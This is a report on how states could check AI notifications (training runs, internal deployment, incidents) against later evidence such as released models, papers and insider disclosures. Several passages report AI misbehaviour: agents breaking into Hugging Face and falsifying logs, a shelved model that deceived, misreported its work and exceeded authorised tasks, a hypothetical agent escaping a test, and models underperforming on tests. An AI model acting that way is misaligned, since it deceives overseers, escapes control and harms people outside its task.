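# Confirming AI notifications through evidence that surfaces later

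## What AI notifications cover and why some can only be checked later

An AI notification is a statement from one state to another, required by an agreement between them, that a specified event in the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence has happened or will happen. These notifiable events might include training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) above a certain size, the first use of a new model inside the company that built it, or incidents in which an AI system did serious damage. The most prominent arrangement is the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, which covers only incidents and had mostly not been put into practice by early December 2026.

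A foreign government can watch some of the events that AI notifications cover as they happen. Others leave no evidence outside the building at the time, so the receiving state can check the notice only when evidence surfaces later, for instance in a released model or a former employee's account. There is no known public record of one state sending another an AI notification, so the evidence on how well later checking works comes from AI companies' disclosures and older arms control, neither of which closely matches AI notifications between states.

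### What a notification is for

Diplomats class notifications as confidence-building measures, steps that reduce uncertainty between states without disarming either. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives older examples, such as direct lines for nuclear crises, reports on weapons transfers, and exchanges of data on troop movements. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, where participants proposed six measures for AI. Of these, crisis hotlines and incident sharing are the closest to a notification.

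AI notifications are meant to keep a rival from drawing the wrong conclusion about an incident. Suppose an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers on its own) escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A message within hours, identifying the source and describing what the company has done to stop it, gives them another explanation to check before they respond. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who argued that designated contacts and agreed procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In his view, the two sides can set these up without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share vulnerabilities.

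A limit forbids an action, and a state breaches it by taking that action. A notification agreement lets a state act as it likes provided that it tells the other, so a state breaches it by staying silent or giving a false account. In Peru in November 2024, the United States and China agreed to a limit that keeps AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, whereas the incident channel of 2026 forbids nothing.

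That difference makes notifications easier to agree on. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for restrictions as a trap. Washington is wary too. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Notification requires less of states, but a useful notice about a training run still reveals something about the sender's programme, and Shoker and colleagues observed that states often balk at security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities.

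### The US-China channel as it stands

The idea predates the current Trump administration. Xi Jinping appeared serious about an emergency line for AI at a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times. When the delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. The Trump administration took little interest until spring 2026, when the American developer Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people across government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

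On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later, the White House announced the result in a fact sheet on Xi's state visit. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) describes its two parts: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

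Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports him saying that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. More than six weeks after the announcement, he still described only an agreement to build the channel.

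Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that details of the channel were due within days, but the public accounts of the meeting contain none. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported, citing Reuters. The next day he announced "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

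Bessent also reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This is a limit, not a notification, but it shows how loosely the two governments have worked so far. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

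News from early December adds little. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described growing contacts between the two militaries, including a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but those talks are separate from the AI channel. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

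Most of what the channel needs to be usable is still undefined. The September fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted that it also names no operating procedure or offices in charge. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) found no start date and no indication of what information each side would pass on.

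Outside analysts have made different guesses about what would trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that harms nobody would call for a notification on Triolo's view but probably not on Chan's. Triolo added that before the two governments could settle a threshold for notifying each other, both would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

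The two governments have announced nothing that obliges either of them to report a training run or the internal use of a model. Such notices would need a further agreement, and they would also be the hardest for a rival to check.

### Which events leave a trace at the time

A new data centre is easy to see, so a government could hardly deny for long that it had built one. Construction takes many months and needs land, power lines and cooling equipment, all of which show up on satellite images. Neighbours notice too, and KJZZ has reported complaints about noise and pollution from data centres in the United States.

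A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, but from the outside the data centre looks much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which fits on a few storage drives. A notifiable run could also take place in a third country that has no part in the agreement, in a data centre whose owner may not know what the customer is computing. Chinese companies have rented capacity in Southeast Asian data centres equipped with advanced American chips to train their models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

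An algorithmic advance leaves even less evidence. It is a method for getting a better model out of the same chips, and exists in code, in notes and in the heads of a research team. It also makes the evidence from buildings misleading, because a rival who counts data centres will underestimate a state that has learned to use them better.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, has its engineers use it from February to write code and run experiments for the next model, and first sells access to it in August. For six months, the company uses a system that no outsider has tried, while foreign governments judge the company by its older product. Those months matter to a rival because the new model may already be speeding up the company's research, but the rival sees no change.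 How much a rival learns depends largely on what the developer discloses. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its power, and officials in Washington and Beijing took alarm only because the company had announced the model publicly.

How easily a receiving state can check a report of an incident depends partly on where the harm falls. If an AI system disables a hospital, the victim will look for the cause and may well be in the receiving state. When a system breaks out of its test environment but gets no further than the company's own network, the only evidence is in logs that the company holds. A contained incident like this may still be the more useful warning to a rival about what the model can do.

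The sender may also not know everything a model can do. Shoker and colleagues noted that developers often discover a model's capabilities only through further testing after training. An honest notice sent on the day a training run ends can therefore be accurate about the run's size but badly wrong about the model's abilities.

### False, missing, late and vague notices

Notices can fail in several ways. Suppose two states agree to notify each other within 30 days whenever a developer on their territory completes a training run above a set size. A company in the first state then completes such a run on 1 March.

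| Notice | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False | A notification that misstates what happened | The first state reports a run half as large as the real one |
| Missing | Silence about an event that the agreement required the state to notify | The deadline of 31 March passes without a message |
| Late | An accurate notification that arrives after the deadline | A correct report arrives on 20 May |
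| Vague | A notification so loosely worded that almost any later finding would fit it | The first state reports "continued progress in large-scale training" |

Between 31 March and 20 May, the second state cannot tell whether the notice is late or missing. It may not even suspect a problem, because a state with nothing to report would also send no notice. A vague notice is a different problem because it contains so little that later evidence can hardly show it to be false.

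None of these terms implies bad intent. Deliberate concealment means that a government knew of the event and chose to hide or misstate it. But a government may also stay silent because it never learned what its own companies did, and most developers of advanced models are private. Before a notice can go out, someone at the company has to detect the event, the company has to tell an agency (reporting laws, where they exist, push it to do so), and the agency has to recognise that the event is notifiable and pass it to whoever sends the notices. If any of these steps fails, other countries receive no notice, just as if the government had concealed the event. Lim and Kok listed the private sector's absence as one weakness of the proposed US-China system. A company may also be misled by its own AI systems. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing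 AI models, in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cited.

A suspicious rival will not readily accept a government's claim that it did not know what a company was doing. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, and added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. That dispute was not about a notification, but a dispute over a missing one would probably also involve evidence about a company's conduct and an argument about what its government knew. A former employee's documents might prove that a run took place and that the company hid its size, but they would prove bad faith by the state only if they also showed that officials knew.

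### Exposure lag, deterrence and reassurance

Exposure is the moment when the receiving state obtains credible evidence that a notice was false or missing, and the exposure lag is the time from the event to that moment. Suppose the first state sends no notice of the run of 1 March, and on 1 September a former employee gives the second state documents that describe it. The exposure lag is 184 days. For the last 154 of those days, after the deadline had passed, the first state was in breach and the second state could not tell.

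Exposure can happen in secret. An intelligence service might obtain the same documents in May and keep quiet to protect its source, and the first state would still believe its concealment had worked.

Late confirmation is evidence, arriving after the event, that a notice was true. If the first state accurately reports the run on 20 March and the company publishes a technical paper with matching dates and figures on 15 November, the second state gets its confirmation eight and a half months after the run ended. Until then, it cannot tell the notice from a well-made false one.

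Evidence that surfaces later can deter the sender and reassure the receiver. Deterrence here means the effect of expected exposure, and its consequences, on a state's decision to send a false notice or no notice at all. Reassurance means a justified drop in the receiving state's suspicion about what its rival is doing. Reassurance can occur without deterrence. For example, a state that watches a data centre go up on satellite images can be satisfied about that building even if fear of exposure played no part in the builder's honesty.

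The prospect of exposure can deter a state from lying without reassuring its rival. Suppose the leaders of the first state expect an employee to talk within a year, decide that being caught lying would be too damaging, and so report every run truthfully. The second state still receives only notices it cannot yet check, and a government confident of keeping its secrets could have sent identical-looking ones. Because the second state cannot observe the first's deliberations, it has to wait for confirmation. By the time that arrives, the first state may have trained another model, for which the second again has only its rival's word.

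## What released models and published papers reveal about earlier work

When a company releases a model, foreign governments get their first chance to examine work the company finished weeks or months earlier. They can test the model and compare the results with the notices they have received. Published papers can supply details that no test can recover, such as the number of chips the developer used. Governments can do all this without spies or informants, but only if the developer releases or publishes something.

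### Working back from a model to its training

Suppose the two states in the earlier example notify each other of training runs that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's law SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog. A company in the first state releases a model, and analysts in the second state want to know whether it came from a run that the first state should have reported.

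Analysts start with the model's capability. Developers can prepare a model for a particular test, but a score that combines many tests is harder to distort. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Globaia, a site that charts the scores, the index uses models that took several tests to estimate how difficult each test is, then fits one number per model. Analysts can therefore compare two models that took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, so only the distance between two scores is meaningful. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

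Testing adds little delay. The data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 already covered models released on 13 August. The scores have margins of error. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, and Globaia notes that this can move older scores by a few points.

The version on sale may also be weaker than the one the company has. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but limited its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A foreign analyst with an ordinary account would have underestimated the model. Some models also score below their actual ability in tests, either because their developer designed them to or because of their own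 behaviour.

The analysts next compare the score with the frontier, the best score that any released model had reached by a given date. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. In an earlier analysis, it estimated a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024.

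This trend is a poor way to date a model. Epoch AI calculates a band that should contain nine out of ten new frontier models. A score of 162 lies on the trend line in June 2026 but falls inside the band from late February to early September, a window of more than six months even for a company at the frontier. Companies behind the frontier reach the same score later, and Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

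The model's knowledge is a better clue to the date. Developers train a model on text collected up to some point, called the knowledge cutoff. Testers can look for this cutoff by switching off web search and asking about events month by month until the answers fail. This method gives only the earliest date that training could have ended. A model that correctly reports the result of a May election can't have finished training before May, but it could have finished in June or December.

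Even that date can be unreliable. People keep writing about any given month for years, so a model's training data includes relatively little about the last months before its cutoff, and the model can look older than it is. A developer may also take a base model from a much earlier run and train it further on recent text. Testers would then find a recent cutoff and could miss that the main run took place a year earlier. A developer who wanted to mislead testers could leave out recent text, though this would make the product less useful.

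The amount of computing is harder still to estimate. For a model of the standard design, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations in training, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold in the example.

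If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. The weights don't show the amount of training data, so analysts have to rely on the developer's figure or guess. If the company sells the model only as an online service, they have neither number. Speed and price give hints about the model's size, but they also depend on the company's hardware and profit margin. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from its success or failure at tasks and which can take a great deal of computing.

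Sometimes a developer discloses the hardware instead. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 30-day run would total 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations and a 120-day run about 10²⁷, so the number of chips alone doesn't determine the total. But the run would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in twelve days, and few developers would gather 100,000 chips for a shorter run. A rough disclosure may therefore be enough to show that a notice was due for a very large run, though runs near the threshold would remain in doubt.

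Distillation can make a model's capability a poor guide to the computing used to train it. A developer who distils a model trains it on a stronger model's answers, and so gains some of the stronger model's ability with much less computing. If the company in the first state distilled a foreign model, its own training run may have been small, and a rival who inferred a large run from the high score would accuse the company wrongly. The American complaint of September 2026 about six Chinese firms concerned this kind of extraction.

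A company can also distil its own unreleased model into a cheaper one for sale. Analysts might then correctly estimate the computing used to train the cheaper model but miss the much larger training run that produced the original.

### What an eight-point gap can show

Suppose that no model the first state has notified scores above 153, and that the new release scores 161. At 14 points a year, the eight-point gap equals nearly seven months of frontier progress (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years).

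Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed just under eight months later, are exactly this far apart in Epoch AI's data. Their 90% intervals don't overlap. Comparing the extremes of both intervals, which exaggerates the uncertainty, gives a gap of 3.7 to 13.2 points, equivalent to three to eleven months.

The second state can therefore be fairly sure that its rival has a better model than any the rival has notified. It is less clear whether the rival broke the agreement, because the agreement covers the size of training runs, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about threefold to sixfold a year, with error bars far wider than that range.

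Suppose that a company in the second state reached 161 a year earlier with a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency has tripled since, matching that score now takes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the first state should have sent a notice. If efficiency has improved sixfold, 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations are enough, and the first state owed no notice. The two central estimates give opposite answers even before anyone allows for their errors or for distillation, so the score can't show that the run crossed the threshold.

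The second state still has good reason to ask about the gap. The other government could answer, truthfully or not, that its company had found better methods, and testing the model further would not show whether the answer was true.

Access to the data centres would help less than one might expect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how states could check that nobody was conducting a training run above a set size. They assumed extensive cooperation, including physical inspections, and still counted efficiency gains and distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, among the main difficulties. A state could spread a large run over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. An analyst who has only the finished model can't tell how many sites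 took part.

### How long models stay inside before release

When a concealed run comes to light through a model's release, the exposure lag is at least as long as the time the company kept the model internal. Developers rarely publish the dates when training ended or internal use began.

If outside testers had access to a model on some date, the model existed by then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects such dates from developers' and testers' documents. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The oldest case is GPT-4, which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe in August 2022 and released in March 2023.

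Other sources help date internal work on two models from 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had still not released it to the public four months later. OpenAI had run internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra by 7 August, when Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

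| Model | Existed by | Public release | Minimum gap | Source for the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos | 24 February 2026 | None by late June 2026 | 4 months | *Beware delaying public deployment* |
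| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks | Axios |

The short gaps in the table probably reflect testing schedules more than the length of internal use. Companies often give outsiders a nearly finished version shortly before launch, after their own staff have worked with the model for some time. Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the models behind the major AI products each spend months inside the company before release. Mythos is the only model in the table with a stated date for internal deployment, and its gap is the longest since GPT-4.

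A seven-month delay before release would matter more now than it did for GPT-4. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, such as GPT-4. Seven months adds 3.5 points at that pace, but about 8 at the current 14 points a year. If a company's internal work keeps up with the frontier, a rival who tests its new release after such a delay is examining a model well behind what the company has internally.

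### Models that never go on sale

Some models are never released, so rivals cannot test them. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

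Outsiders know this much only because OpenAI explained its decision. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* places the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at the company's developer conference that autumn. Outsiders could try Sol, but they could not have learned how capable the shelved Astra was by testing it.

A shelved model can leave traces in its successors. OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which also relied on the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 uses that base, outsiders can now test the product of a training run that had ended by late September. They would struggle to separate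 what the base could already do from what OpenAI added in the seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1.

Outsiders have learned of other internal models by accident. Fortune (2026) reported that one OpenAI model that played a key part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has never had a public name, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart added that OpenAI had built it for internal research and never meant to release it. Without the break-in, outsiders might never have heard of it. According to Delaney and Acharya, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. Most of these may have been minor variants, but a developer's product list still seems to cover only a small part of its work.

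In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems remain in service. They reasoned that a model that can do the work of AI researchers speeds up the company that owns it, and that selling access would speed up its competitors too.

AI researchers disagree about whether companies will release models that can meaningfully accelerate AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty gave a clear answer on this question. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them suggested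 it would vary by company.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding or research capabilities for themselves. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to classify the answers, so neither number reliably measures opinion in the field.

Twelve interviewees said that keeping the model secret would deny it to competitors, and ten mentioned scarce chips, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Ten cited the need for revenue as a reason to release the model. One of these, a startup founder, thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors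 that sales are growing.

Interviewees also described a middle course, in which a company sells a weaker version of a model and keeps the original. One expected companies to train a large base model and distil it into cheaper models for customers. They would withhold the base model itself because it is expensive to run and easy for others to distil. A rival that saw regular releases and steady progress could easily conclude that nothing was being withheld.

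Later events give some support to those who expected release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how far a model can speed up the development of new AI. Commercial pressure evidently outweighed secrecy in that case. But the release doesn't show whether OpenAI is using something better.

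The interviewees generally used "internal" to mean that a company withholds a model from the public, not necessarily from its government. A government could therefore know about such a model and send an accurate notice of its internal deployment, but the receiving state would have no public product to check the notice against.

Safety policy can make this problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its author reasons that an AI company will use each model to help build a more capable successor, and that the internal model will shape the successor's goals. By the time someone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to correct a fault that entered earlier. A long delay also leaves the public and most officials judging AI by an outdated product.

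The essay's author concedes that releasing a model has downsides. Criminals can misuse a public model, and competitors can distil it or use it in their own research. The author thinks the help to competitors is plausibly the biggest downside, but guesses that the benefits are greater, and holds the whole view tentatively.

A state that relies on releases to check notices has its own reason to dislike such delays, because each extra month of testing before release adds a month to the exposure lag. The essay lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that could delay releases. In a footnote, it suggests that companies should release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for research internally. A rival could then test such a model before the company deployed it internally. The rival could also use the model in its own laboratories,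 so few governments would welcome the idea for their leading companies.

### Papers, system cards and other publications

A paper can reveal details that a finished model doesn't, including the chips, the hours and the failed attempts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 together with a first paper. A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature* on 17 September, with new information about cost and hardware in its supplementary material. DeepSeek said that turning its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The base model had cost roughly another $6 million. DeepSeek also acknowledged using Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States had barred from sale to China in 2022, for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

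DeepSeek reported about 198 hours of training for an experimental version and about 80 hours for R1 itself. On 512 chips, that makes about 142,000 chip-hours. Generating training data took about 5,000 more, and at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $294,000. Readers can confirm that these figures are consistent, but only DeepSeek could record the hours. The dollar figure is also a hypothetical rental cost that excludes failed experiments.

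If China had notified another state of this training run with the same figures, the *Nature* paper would have provided modest late confirmation, because both the notice and the paper would have relied on DeepSeek's own records. Peer review adds some assurance because referees can demand missing details, but they don't inspect data centres. The paper also shows how hard it is to rule out distillation. DeepSeek denied deliberately training the base model on output from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained some.

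Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and similar documents around a launch. These appear much sooner than journal papers and sometimes contain dates. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stated that it had restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August 2026 after a pause. That was useful to anyone following the company's training, but they couldn't work out the size of the run from the date. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a compulsory check of the model's behaviour before internal use. A foreign government can learn from this that internal use came after the check, but not the day it began.

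The developer controls the release of all this material, and its government can control it indirectly by pressing the developer to keep quiet. A government that has sent a true notice has little to fear from a paper with matching figures, but one that has concealed a run can make sure that no paper about it appears. The other state won't notice that the paper is missing because it doesn't know about the run.

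Suppose, for illustration, that the second state thinks a notice is equally likely to be true or false. It expects a matching paper to follow 30% of true notices, because developers describe few runs in detail, and 5% of false ones, because inventing consistent figures is risky. If a matching paper appears, the probability that the notice is true rises from 50% to 86%. If none appears, it falls only to 42%. Publication therefore does more to confirm true notices than to expose false ones. It exposes a false notice mainly when a company accidentally publishes a date or number of chips that its government had misstated.

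Some publications reveal a model through its output. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians could confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. The manuscripts were good evidence that OpenAI had a system with unusual mathematical ability and was using it internally. If the United States had been required to give notice of that deployment and had not done so, the manuscripts would have exposed the omission.

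They would have done so only because OpenAI wanted credit for the mathematics. The manuscripts also can't show when OpenAI trained the model, how much computing it used, or how many problems the model failed to solve. A company that uses a similar model to improve its own chips or training methods has no reason to publish the results.

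## Disclosure by departing staff and whistleblowers

Companies choose what they release and publish, but they can't fully control what their employees say. An engineer who helped train a concealed model knows about it long before any foreign analyst could test it, and may tell a journalist, a regulator or a foreign government. Employees can expose training runs and internal deployments that would otherwise stay hidden. But a state can't count on them to do so, because most never talk and those who do often know only part of what happened.

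### Who knows what

A large training run needs hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors listed in developers' papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and their lists probably leave out many people who could reveal something, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. The GPT-4 figure excludes everyone at Microsoft, which provided the computing.

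Far fewer people could tell that a notice was false. The engineers know how large the run was but never see the notice, and the diplomats who send it have only the company's figures. An engineer might expose a false notice without realising it, by mentioning a date or a number of chips that a foreign government then compares with its rival's notice.

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how far insiders are ahead of outsiders. Buck imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months from now, and asked how many months ahead it would have to look to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. He guessed 2.5 months, and the employees he asked gave a similar median, though nobody has surveyed them properly.

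A foreign government can't adopt that figure unchanged. Buck already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, so an outsider without those contacts would be further behind. He also judged information by its value for AI safety and ranked new algorithms and model designs as least important, whereas a rival state would probably rank them near the top.

Some secrets have lasted much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for seven months and, as Buck and Anders noted, kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten. They expect competition to narrow the insiders' lead for now, though it could grow again if one company pulls well ahead.

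### Why people speak, and to whom

Employees disclose information out of conscience, anger or ambition, and sometimes by accident. They often stay quiet for fear of losing money, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

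A person with something to reveal can go to a manager, the company's board, a regulator, an outside safety organisation or a journalist. For a notification between states, this choice affects whether the receiving state finds out. A regulator may keep the report confidential, and its government may be the one that sent the false notice. Telling the receiving state directly is far more dangerous. In the United States, stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Some Soviet defectors accepted comparable risks, but a receiving state will more often learn what an employee knows from a newspaper.

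### What insiders have revealed

Insiders at AI companies have exposed a few hidden events. Many more have voiced concern about where the technology is heading. Those concerns may be just as important, but they don't help a foreign government check a notification.

| Case | Event | Became public | Company's response | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | 2022 | June 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | A hidden event |
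| Theft from OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public | A hidden event |
| OpenAI's Q* research | Before late November 2023 | November 2023 | Its chief executive later called the report an "unfortunate leak" | A hidden event, in outline |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | A senior researcher publicly agreed with him | Concern only |
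| OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers | About 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | OpenAI denied that their safety views were the reason | Concern, and a dispute about the dismissals |

The case from India most resembles a missing notice. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine there. A joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve major new models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that, according to Kokotajlo, the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

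The exposure lag was at least 17 months. By then GPT-4 had been on public sale for more than a year, so a foreign government would have learned nothing new about its abilities from Kokotajlo's disclosure. But he did reveal that people outside the laboratory had used the model earlier than announced and without the required approval. If an agreement had required notice of that first use, his account would have exposed the omission.

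The theft at OpenAI took almost as long to come out. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April but decided against a public announcement, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had several hundred employees at the time of the meeting, but the theft did not become public for another 14 months.

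The leak about Q* was much faster but less useful. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*. Reuters had not seen the warning itself. Foreign governments learned from the report of a line of research that led to o1, which OpenAI released ten months later, but they could not tell how capable Q* was or how much computing it had used.

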